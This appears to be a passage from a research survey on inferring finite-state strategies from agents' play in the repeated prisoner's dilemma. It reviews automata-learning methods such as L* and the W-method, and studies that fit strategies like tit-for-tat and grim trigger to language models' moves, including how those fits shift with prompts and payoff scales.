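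Without any of these assumptions, a researcher can still report how far the testing went. Peled and colleagues combine L\* with the W-method. They test each machine L\* proposes, first assuming that the agent has no more states than the machine, then allowing one extra state, then two, until a test fails or time runs out. They return any failed test to L\* as a counterexample. If the proposed machine is grim trigger and time runs out after testing for ten states, the researcher can conclude that the agent is either grim trigger or a machine with more than ten states.

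### Agents that slip or can't start again

L\* treats each answer as correct, which is risky if the agent trembles. The table for tit-for-two-tats uses answers to 11 different sequences. With a tremble rate of 5%, there is a 43% chance that at least one answer is wrong, and a single wrong entry can add a false state or hide a real one. Testing each sequence five times and taking the majority answer reduces that chance to about 1.3%, provided the mistakes don't affect the agent's state.

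A majority vote is unsuitable if the agent randomises deliberately, because the cooperation rate is then part of the strategy. Estimating one rate to within ten percentage points takes about a hundred repetitions. The AALpy library, which von Berg and Aichernig extended to fixed logs, was built mainly for active learning and can also learn probabilistic machines. It estimates the probability of each response by dividing the number of times that response occurred by the number of times the input was tried in that state. The guarantees for testing are harder to extend to probabilistic machines. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to machines that can respond in several ways and to machines with whole-number weights on their arrows, but neither extension covers fixed probabilities of cooperating.

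The researcher also controls only half of each history. If an agent defects 5% of the time after mutual cooperation and its next move depends on its own last one, it takes about 20 attempts to see what it does after one of those defections. (With a language model, one can simply describe the history and ask for the next move.)

All these methods assume that the researcher can restart the agent, which may be impossible if it remembers earlier games or belongs to somebody else. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire showed in 1993 how to learn some machines without restarts by using homing sequences. A homing sequence is a series of partner moves after which the agent's responses reveal its current state, though not necessarily the one it started in. For the lenient–strict–punishing machine, a single defection by the partner is enough. It leaves the machine in lenient if it was already there, and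 in punishing otherwise. The agent's next move shows which, because it cooperates in lenient and defects in punishing.

This doesn't work for grim trigger, because without restarts the researcher gets only one first defection and has to decide when to use it. But according to *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing*, restarts split one long test into several short ones, which may reduce the chance of finding faults that involve extra states.

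### Language models as investigators

The largest direct comparison of watching with experimenting is *RevengeBench* (June 2026), in which Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues asked twelve language models to reconstruct 75 programs from their play. Language models had written the programs for competitions in five games: BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. The targets were the 15 strongest of 40 programs for each game and were 29 to 443 lines long.

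An investigator had five rounds for each target. In each round it saw 20 new games between the target and other programs, along with the positions where its current reconstruction disagreed with the target. It could then revise its code and submit up to five probes. It couldn't place the target directly in a chosen position, so each probe had to be a complete opponent program written to steer the game toward informative positions. The same restriction applies in repeated games, where an experimenter can choose only the partner's moves.

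Rahmani and colleagues tested each reconstruction on positions from new games that the target had played, and measured how far its actions were from the target's. The distance runs from 0, for identical actions, to 1. In BattleSnake, where a move is one of four directions, a distance of 0.15 means the reconstruction chose a different move in 15% of positions. Every investigator started from the same simple program, and the main score is the fraction by which they reduced its distance from the target.

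The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% on average, and the weakest, GPT-oss-120b, closed 34%. None of the twelve models achieved near-complete recovery (at least 99%) on more than 7 of the 75 targets. Stronger players were no harder to reconstruct than weaker ones. The scores are somewhat generous because they use each investigator's best round. Depending on the model, the final reconstruction was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of targets, and an investigator without access to the scores might not know which version to keep.

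The researchers ran four of the models with and without probing to see what it added. The table shows the average distance across the five games, so lower is better.

| Investigator | Watching only | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Rahmani and colleagues report that probing did better in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, although the rounded results in their table show it doing worse in five. The average improvement was only 0.013, with a standard deviation of 0.046 across the 20 combinations, so it could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek v4 Pro. Investigators with probes saw up to 25 more games per target, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra data.

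Probes helped less here than in the earlier example, where three moves separated four machines, but the watchers here started with more evidence. They had seen 100 games against a varied pool of opponents, rather than ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and those games had already drawn out much of the target's behaviour. The scoring also used games against opponents from that pool, so learning how the target behaves in a situation those opponents never create could not improve the score. We can therefore conclude little from this result about how much probes help with rare situations, where the theory suggests they matter most.

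Designing a good probe was itself difficult. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and reach more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. Some models wrote probes that crashed, which used up their allowance without yielding any information.

The investigator's ability also limited recovery in general. GPT-5.5's average distance was 0.15 with the standard tools and low reasoning effort. With different tools and high effort, GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance to 0.08 and closed 83% of the initial distance. Much of what weaker investigators missed was therefore recoverable, and newer models can be expected to find more of it.

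Even imperfect reconstructions helped language models write programs to beat the target. On average, programs written with the recovered code won more often than programs written without it, but less often than programs written with the target's true source code. The test used only targets that the investigators had reconstructed well.

The targets were fixed programs. They responded to their opponents within a game, but they did not learn from one game to the next, hide their strategy or react to being probed. Rahmani and colleagues expect agents that do these things to be much harder to reconstruct. L\* and the W-method also depend on the target being fixed. If an agent notices that its partner is behaving strangely and changes its rule halfway through the experiment, L\* will put answers from before and after the change into one table, and the machine it returns may describe neither rule.

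## What have fits to language models' play found?

Researchers who fit strategies to language models' play usually choose from a short list that economists drew up to describe how people play, so the result is nearly always a familiar label, such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The label may not describe the rule the model follows, and it might change with a different prompt.

### Estimates from SFEM

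*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) applied SFEM to three older models: GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model played 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The researchers varied that probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games at each setting. The prompt contained the rules, the last ten rounds and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run. The candidate strategies were the five common machines, a tit-for-tat that opens with D, and random play.

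Grim trigger was the best-fitting strategy for Llama 3 against every kind of partner. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best fit changed from grim trigger to "always cooperate" when the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time.

Those two labels cannot both describe one rule. A partner that cooperates 70% of the time has a 97% chance of defecting at least once in the first ten rounds, and grim trigger would then defect for the remaining 90. A model that punishes hostile partners permanently but forgives friendlier ones must be responding to how often the partner defects, and none of the candidates does that. One rule that does would cooperate whenever the partner has cooperated in at least seven of the ten rounds in the prompt. Its cooperation rate would be about 5% against a partner that cooperates 40% of the time, 65% against one that cooperates 70% of the time, and 99% against one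 that cooperates 90% of the time. Llama 2's cooperation followed a similar curve, staying near zero until the partner's rate reached 40% and rising most steeply between 60% and 70%. A machine for this rule must track the last ten moves, so it would be far larger than anything on the list.

The grim trigger label is also weak evidence that a model punishes defection when its partner defects often. In a 100-round game against a partner that cooperates half the time, grim trigger cooperates for two rounds on average and then defects for the other 98, so only the first few rounds distinguish it from always defect.

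Fontana and colleagues also found that Llama 2's behaviour depended on how much of the game's history its prompt included. Against a partner that always defected, it soon began to defect, and with only ten rounds in the prompt it kept defecting. With the full history, it gradually returned to cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. A machine fitted to the first 20 rounds would not have captured this return. The other two models showed no such effect of history length.

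Results were tidier for a much newer model, GPT-5.2. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against it. Each person played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another. The researchers reset the model before every game. Some people could not chat with the model, some could chat before the first round of each game, and some before every round. The candidate strategies for the fit were the five common machines and one that punishes for two rounds and then forgives.

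| Estimates for GPT-5.2 | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Two-round punishment | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tremble rate | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Rounds that follow a defection | 46.5% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

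GPT-5.2's tremble rates are low. In the games without chat, the estimated rate for people was 16.5%, so GPT-5.2 kept to the listed strategies much more closely than people did. It also opened with cooperation in at least 90% of games. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, GPT-5.2 was the first to defect only 0.4% of the time.

Anwar and Georgalos attribute the large differences in strategy shares between the columns to the histories GPT-5.2 faced, not to a change in its strategy. Only rounds that follow a defection can separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger or always cooperate. The games without chat have about three times as many such rounds, so the 90% figure for tit-for-tat is the best supported of the three.

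Their explanation may not account for the 43% for grim trigger, though. When players could chat only before the first round, about 10% of their statements set out a grim trigger rule, compared with 1% when they could chat before every round. Players who announced such a rule followed it in 92% of the later rounds. GPT-5.2 received the conversation as input, so in some games it may really have used a harsher rule.

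### Most games match no rule on the list

SFEM always divides the shares among the listed strategies, however badly they fit. Han and colleagues instead checked whether each record of one agent's moves in a game matched a strategy exactly. Their main analysis covers 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five models played against a copy of itself. The games used ten payoff scales and five languages, and each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish. Adding a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, brings the total to 12,000 games, or 24,000 records.

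About 23% of these records matched exactly one of the four rules, 17% matched several and 60% matched none. Nearly all the single matches were with "always cooperate" or "always defect". Tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift was the only match in about 190 records, which is less than 1%.

The neural network that supplied labels applied them much more freely. It labelled 2,277 records as tit-for-tat and 2,972 as win-stay-lose-shift, but 94.6% of the first group and 97.1% of the second matched none of the rules. Occasional mistakes are not enough to explain this, because a player using tit-for-tat would have to depart from it in about a quarter of all rounds for only 5% of its ten-round records to match exactly. Han and colleagues describe the labels as resemblances and do not claim that any model was running these strategies.

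The fit varied widely between models. In the table below, "small payoffs" refers to the two scales at which no number in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | One rule fits, small payoffs | One rule fits, larger payoffs | Rounds in ten that break the nearest rule | Cooperation across payoff scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 3.5% | 2.1 | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 9.8% | 7.6% | 2.1 | 44–68% |
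| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 32.2% | 15.6% | 1.1 | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.1% | 53.6% | 0.7 | 40–49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 44.6% | 17.1% | 0.7 | 27–91% |

An average of 2.1 rule-breaking rounds is not a close fit. A player who flipped a coin every round would break the closer of "always cooperate" and "always defect" in only 3.8 rounds on average, and the closest of all four rules in even fewer.

Han and colleagues conclude that most models' play moved away from the four rules as the payoffs grew. The evidence supports this for Claude, Gemini and Qwen, which broke the nearest rule more often at the largest scale than at the smallest. Grok's fall from 44.6% to 17.1% is misleading. Grok cooperated much more when the payoffs were larger, and unbroken mutual cooperation fits three of the rules, so many of its records moved from the "one rule" group to the "several rules" group. The number of rounds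 in which it broke the nearest rule fell from 0.92 to 0.37.

They also report that the models' moves depended more on their own last move than on their partner's. This result also needs care, because the calculation combines agents with different instructions. Qwen cooperated in 80% of rounds when its prompt described it as selfish and in only 7% when its prompt described it as cooperative, possibly because the prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation, in which "cooperative" could mean helping the interrogator. Even if each Qwen agent had chosen its moves at random at those rates, ignoring the history, the combined data would show Qwen cooperating 54 percentage points more often after its own cooperation than after its own defection.

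*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, drew firmer conclusions from an earlier set of games. The researchers trained a network to recognise the same four strategies in simulated play, with error rates of 0 and 5%, then kept only the language-model games in which the network gave one strategy a probability above 0.9. The most common label was win-stay-lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%), and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%).

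The 0.9 threshold does not guarantee a good fit. The network divides a total probability of 1 among four strategies, so a high score for win-stay-lose-shift means that the record looks much more like that strategy than like the other three. The agent could still have broken the rule in several rounds. In the later study, 97.1% of the records with this label matched no rule, which is a good reason to doubt the earlier shares. Huynh and colleagues also counted every rule that fitted a game exactly, so a game of unbroken mutual cooperation added to three totals.

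Some of the paper's findings contradict each other. In the main text, prompts in Arabic and Vietnamese produced the most unconditional defection, but in the appendix, English produced the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. The appendix was supposed to use the network's labels alone, without the extra rules that fitted, so the labelling method alone may reverse the result. The conclusion also describes Llama as frequently playing always defect, although its most common label was win-stay-lose-shift.

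### Asking for a move after every outcome

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked the models directly for their moves instead of fitting logs. They asked each model 50 times for its move in the opening round and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, using settings that make the output nearly deterministic. The prompt called the two actions L and R and did not mention cooperation or a dilemma. The payoffs were the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1.

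All five models cooperated every time after mutual cooperation. Their full tables looked like this:

- **Claude Sonnet 4** defected only after CD, when it had cooperated and the partner had defected. This strategy is known as Forgiver.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro** played a random version of win-stay-lose-shift. It cooperated 41 times out of 50 in the opening round and 21 times after DD.
- **GPT-4o** played grim trigger.
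- **GPT-5** was between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver. These differ only after DC, where it cooperated 27 times.
- **Llama 3.3 70B** played a generous version of tit-for-tat. It cooperated 13 times after CD, 49 times after DC and 28 times after DD.

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver all cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Which name a model gets therefore depends entirely on its entries for DC and DD, which give its move after it has defected. Logs of cooperative agents contain very few such moves, and the five models differed most on these two entries.

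Forgiver returns to cooperation after defecting once, so a partner that always defects against it earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. If there is any chance that the game will end, defecting earns slightly more, so Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

This method fills in entries that a log would leave blank, but it cannot show that a model uses a memory-one rule. The prompt contains only the last round, so the answers will form a memory-one table even if a longer history would change the model's choices.

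Pal and colleagues also ran a version whose prompt showed the last two rounds. With only one round in the prompt, GPT-5 defected every time after CD. With two, it would cooperate after CD if it had exploited the partner in the round before that, which amounts to accepting one retaliation for its own defection. No memory-one table can represent this rule, because it depends on the last two rounds.

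Claude's table also changed, but the change matters less. Claude defected after CC if the partner alone had defected in the round before that. Claude always defects immediately after CD, so this history would occur only after an error.

The method needs about four times as many questions for each added round of memory. One round takes five questions, two take 21, three take 85 and four take 341. Estimating a probability also requires repeating each question.

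The researchers also had the models play ten-round games against each other and against themselves, with the full history in the prompt. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, and no other model defected at all. These games match the tables on the opening move and the move after CC, but they barely test the other three entries. The tables also missed GPT-5's last-round defection. A machine that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth needs ten states.

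### How much the fit depends on the prompt

Pal and colleagues repeated the one-round questions with one sentence added to the prompt. The table shows the strategies they inferred for three of the five models.

| Sentence added | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Between win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Almost always defect | Random version of win-stay-lose-shift | Grim trigger |
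| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect, with some cooperation in round one | Always defect, with some cooperation in round one |
| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay-lose-shift | Little change | Grim trigger |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

We would expect an instruction to exploit the partner to change a model's play. The second row is more worrying. The original prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, so telling the model to maximise its points added very little information, yet it turned Claude from a forgiving player into one that almost always defected. Fontana and colleagues' prompts contained a similar instruction, so we can't tell whether their models would have played differently under the neutral wording.

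Adding a sentence about when the game would end had a similar effect. Llama changed from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger when the prompt gave a probability that the game would stop after each round, whether that probability was 1% or 50%. Claude played Forgiver throughout. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations as the probability rose, as theory predicts.

The models also responded to real changes in incentives, mostly in sensible directions. In other experiments, players always earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, and the researchers raised the gain for defecting from 0 to 10. GPT-4o moved from win-stay-lose-shift to grim trigger, and GPT-5 moved from Forgiver to something close to always defect. Claude kept playing Forgiver until the gain reached 10, when mutual cooperation no longer earned more than mutual defection, then switched to tit-for-tat.

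Han and colleagues' payoff scales are a stricter test because they do not change the incentives. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and the researchers multiplied all four by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. A player that cared only about the penalties would play the same way at every scale. But the share of Grok's records labeled always defect fell from 66.5% at the smallest scale to 8.8% at the largest, while the share labeled always cooperate rose from 18% to 79%. Much of the change was already visible in the first round, before there was any history to respond to. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 percentage points across the scales, which a fitted machine would represent as a different starting state.

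The effect of calling a model selfish in its prompt also depended on the scale. At the two smallest scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 22 percentage points more often when its prompt called it selfish than when the prompt called it cooperative. At the larger scales, it cooperated 21 points less often when called selfish. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed the same reversal.

The effect of language differed by model. Averaged over all the scales, Claude cooperated in about 24% of rounds in Vietnamese and 57% in Chinese, while Grok cooperated in 84% in Vietnamese and 60% in Chinese. Some of these differences may come from the wording, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward. Either way, the results do not support the general claim that some languages make models more cooperative.

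Chance explains little of this variation, at least for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When Han and colleagues repeated that model's games at four scales, its cooperation rate changed by less than four percentage points each time, compared with a variation of 19 points across the ten scales.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, are more optimistic that models play consistently. They entered language models in seven tournaments alongside ten programmed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. They report persistent "strategic fingerprints": Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this greatly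 hurt their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation.

All the models in these tournaments were given the same prompts, so the fingerprints show at most that the models differed under one wording. Claude also took part in only one tournament. Its forgiving style there agrees with the Forgiver table for Claude Sonnet 4, but not with the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated in 41% of rounds and was most often labelled "always defect", so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will play.

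### Different versions and newer models

In three of the studies, researchers gave the same prompts to an older and a newer model from the same company, and each study found differences between the two. Against fairly cooperative partners, "always cooperate" best fitted Llama 2's play, and grim trigger best fitted Llama 3's. GPT-4o played grim trigger, while GPT-5 often returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner. At the two smallest payoff scales, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cooperated 58 percentage points more often when its prompt called it cooperative, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 46 points less often when its prompt did.

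The next table lists the models that the six studies tested and how much of the game each model could see.

| Study | Models | History in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fontana and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B | Last ten rounds |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | Up to 20 moves |
| Huynh and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large | All earlier rounds |
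| Pal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B | Last one or two rounds; all rounds in the ten-round games |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | All earlier rounds and any chat |
| Han and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B, Grok 4.20 | All earlier rounds |

The most recent runs, in the last row, are from August and September 2026. Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite are their companies' smaller and cheaper models, and Grok 4.20 ran in non-reasoning mode. Larger models, or agents that reason at length before each move, might follow a rule more consistently, as GPT-5.2 did at medium reasoning effort. But GPT-5.2 played different partners under a different prompt, so we can't tell how much of its consistency came from the model.

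## Where does a small machine miss the agent's real policy?

When GPT-5.2 played people without chat, only about 3% of its moves departed from SFEM's listed strategies. That is a close fit, but how much those moves matter depends on how they affect the rest of the game. They may be harmless accidents, or they may come from a rule that the fitted machine lacks.

### Small slips with lasting effects

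Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat and each trembles in 1% of rounds. A tit-for-tat machine without trembles predicts each agent's next move correctly 99% of the time. It also predicts that the two agents will cooperate forever and each earn 3 points a round, but in the long run they average only 2.25.

The chance of each outcome given the previous round's outcome shows why. After CD, for example, the first agent intends to defect and the second intends to cooperate, so DC follows unless one of them makes a mistake.

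| This round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| CD | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| DC | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| DD | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

Every column adds up to 100%, so if the four outcomes are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Kim and colleagues note that a table like this, with no zero entries, has only one stable long-run pattern. The four outcomes are therefore equally likely in the long run, and the average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

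The chance of cooperation falls slowly towards 50%. An agent cooperates in round t with probability (1 + 0.98^t)/2, which is 91% in round 10 and 57% in round 100. The agents average 2.94 points a round over ten rounds, 2.62 over 100 and 2.29 over 1,000, so a researcher with only ten-round games would hardly notice the problem.

Two win-stay-lose-shift players with the same tremble rate do much better. Each slip lowers their average payoff from 3 points to 2.5 in that round and 1 in the next. One of them slips in about 2% of rounds, which reduces their payoff by about 0.05 points a round, to 2.95. The machine without trembles predicts 99% of moves for both pairs, but its payoff forecast is nearly right for this pair and badly wrong for the other.

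The quick recovery depends on both players moving at the same time. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* studies a version in which players take turns, and neither win-stay-lose-shift nor tit-for-tat corrects its errors against itself in that version. Two win-stay-lose-shift players earned 106.5 points over a game and two tit-for-tat players earned 104.5, compared with 174.8 for two Forgiver players.

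Adding the 1% tremble rate to the machine corrects the forecast for tit-for-tat, but it isn't enough for an agent that responds to its own mistakes. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a strategy called TFT-ATFT, which plays tit-for-tat until it defects by mistake during mutual cooperation. It then does the opposite of its partner's last move until cooperation resumes. When both players use this strategy, such a mistake spoils three rounds, and at a 1% tremble rate they earn about 2.94 points a round.

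Tit-for-tat predicts about 96% of the agents' moves, missing only each slip and the three moves that follow. But a tit-for-tat machine that errs on 4% of moves predicts a long-run average of 2.25 points per round. TFT-ATFT needs only four states, but its transitions must depend on the agent's own moves as well as the partner's. We can look for such a rule in a language model by adding an accidental defection to the history in its prompt and seeing what it does next.

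### Rules that look further back

Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, let people build strategies from if-then rules of any length. When several rules matched the recent history, the longest one determined the move. Each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round. Of the 82 people analyzed, 65 at least once used a rule that looked back three or more rounds, and 40 at some point had a rule for defecting after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation. Romero and Rosokha suggest that such defection rules may be useful for checking whether a partner can be exploited, which is worth more in a long game.

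They then ran the 82 finished strategies against each other on a computer. Cooperation fell from 69% in the first four rounds of a game to 54% in the last four. When they deleted every rule that looked back more than one round, it fell only to 66%. (They deleted all the longer rules at once, so the defections after mutual cooperation may not explain the whole difference.)

In a further simulation, SFEM almost completely missed a rule that every player followed. Romero and Rosokha gave 82 simulated players eight common strategies and a 5% tremble rate, then added a rule to every player for defecting after three rounds of mutual cooperation. The cooperation rate fell from 51% to 35%, but SFEM's estimated strategy shares barely changed, with tit-for-tat staying at 30%. The main change was in the estimated tremble rate, which rose from 5% to 9% because SFEM counted planned defections as accidents.

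The rule was not on the list, though a small machine could have represented it. Tit-for-tat with this addition needs four states, three that cooperate and one that defects, and against a partner that always cooperates it would defect every fourth round. We can find such omissions by checking where the mismatches fall. Trembles should be about equally common after every history, but these extra defections all follow three rounds of mutual cooperation.

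### Counting rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models in games including ten-round games whose prompts stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round one, stayed above 54% through round nine and fell to 0% in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% to 57%. Gemini's drop must come from counting rounds, but Claude's average could also reflect its partners' earlier behavior.

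Modeling an agent that plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects takes 17 states, because most rounds require both a cooperating and a defecting state. A two-state tit-for-tat machine would still predict at least nine of the agent's ten moves. Giving that machine the number of remaining rounds as an input would be much simpler than adding 15 states.

An agent can respond to the length of a game without counting rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the prompt gave a chance of another round than when it gave a fixed length, but did not defect more in the last round. A machine for this agent would need to represent the kind of ending the prompt described, but not the round number.

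The log also needs to record what the agent knew. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompts showed only the current round number, not the total. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The researchers first compared this with the theoretical prediction for a known last round, then corrected the paper because that prediction did not apply.

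People sometimes count rounds even in games with no fixed last round. In *Learning to Trust*, Warnick and Slonim (1999) inferred machines that counted rounds from play in such trust games. They concluded that the players who could return money misjudged the chance that the game would end, a form of the gambler's fallacy.

Two agents can stop cooperating late in a game for different reasons. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), language models played a six-player game in which each player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, everyone might lose their savings. The table shows how often three of the models contributed nothing in round ten.

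| Model | Target already reached | Reached if the others pay 2 each | Agent's own 2 also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 13% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80% | 93% | 93% |

Qwen almost always skipped the last payment, even when its group needed it. When the pool reached the target early, Qwen still paid in 99% of its moves in rounds seven to nine, whereas Claude stopped paying 90% of the time. A machine for Qwen therefore has to count rounds, while one for Claude has to track the pool. Running games of different announced lengths or reporting accuracy round by round would distinguish the two rules.

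### Choices that are really random

Consider an agent that cooperates 99% of the time after its partner cooperates and 30% of the time after its partner defects. If two such agents play each other, their long-run cooperation rate x satisfies

x = 0.99x + 0.3(1 − x)

so they cooperate in about 97% of rounds. Tit-for-tat predicts 98% of their moves. But a tit-for-tat machine with a 2% tremble rate in both states predicts that they will cooperate only half the time. The total number of departures is right, but the machine puts most of them in the wrong place. It allows for far too little forgiveness after a defection and too many slips after cooperation. Estimating a separate rate for each state solves the problem.

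A mixture of strategies is harder to spot. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat in half its games and grim trigger in the other half, and its partner defects in round one and cooperates for the remaining nine rounds. From round three on, the agent cooperates in the tit-for-tat games and defects in the grim trigger games. If we pool all the games into one memory-one table, the agent appears to cooperate one time in nine after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. A machine built from that table predicts 11% cooperation in round three, rising to 61% in round ten, but the actual rate is 50% in both rounds.

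We can tell a mixture from a random rule by comparing the agent's choices after the same outcome within a game. An agent that chooses at random each time will sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect. Here the agent always responds to the same outcome in the same way within a game, and its response differs only between games. A four-state machine with a random starting state can represent this mixture exactly.

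### Agents that learn about their partner

Suppose an agent starts a game believing its partner is equally likely to be friendly, cooperating 90% of the time, or hostile, cooperating 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each cooperation multiplies the odds that the partner is friendly by 9, and each defection divides them by 9. If the agent cooperates whenever a friendly partner is at least as likely as a hostile one, it cooperates whenever its partner has cooperated at least half the time. This strategy is called go-by-majority, and no finite-state machine can play it in a game of unlimited length. In ten-round games, however, its moves can match those of a familiar machine.

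| Partner's moves | Agent's moves | Familiar machine that fits |
|---|---|---|
| D and C in turn | C and D in turn | Tit-for-tat |
| Five D, then five C | C, then nine D | Grim trigger |
| Five C, then five D | Ten C | Always cooperate |

Each label fits all ten rounds perfectly, so a researcher who saw the agent play only one kind of partner would have no reason to doubt it. The agent follows the same rule throughout while updating its estimate of its partner. Llama 2 cooperated more when its partner's cooperation rate was higher, which would be consistent with a rule like this but doesn't prove that the model estimates anything.

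There is better evidence that language models form such estimates. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated two-action games against partners that chose each action with a fixed probability. Estimates of that probability decoded from the models' internal activity were more accurate than the ones the models stated in words. The first and most recent rounds influenced the internal estimates most, and the estimates moved further from Bayes' rule as games went on. But the models' moves responded only weakly to these estimates, so an agent can carry information about its partner that has little effect on its play.

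We can test for learning with pairs of histories that end the same way but begin differently. Tit-for-tat cooperates after five defections and a cooperation, just as it does after six cooperations. The agent in the table defects after the first history and cooperates after the second.

Montero-Porras and colleagues fitted separate models to human play in rounds 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 and 76–100. In each model, a hidden state gives the probability of each reply to each previous outcome, and a player can move to a later state but never return to an earlier one. This suits a player who gradually settles on a rule, but it would be a poor model of the agent in the table, whose estimate can go up and down.

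### Inputs the machine never receives

All these machines take only moves as input. If an agent plays tit-for-tat under one prompt and always defects under another, no single machine of this kind can represent both strategies, however many states it has. The machine has no input before the first round, so it must make the same first move under both prompts.

We could let the starting state depend on the prompt, or fit a separate machine to each prompt. Either way, the number of conditions grows quickly, because wording, language and payoff scale can all change how a model plays. Three wordings, five languages and ten scales make 150 conditions, each of which might need its own machine.

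The Prisoner's Dilemma case study in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) has a useful design for finding out which inputs matter. It keeps the payoffs and the ten-round length fixed, varies the persona, the instructions and the format in which the agent receives its memory of earlier rounds, and runs 30 games in each condition. The memory format is easy to overlook because two prompts can contain the same history in different forms.

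Another test is to remove an input and see whether predictions get worse. Huynh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each model's moves in the pool game, and leaving out the risk of losing everything did not make any of the trees less accurate. But when they told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, GPT-5.6 Luna began to pay little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high. An input that seems irrelevant under one prompt can matter under another.

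### Measuring the miss

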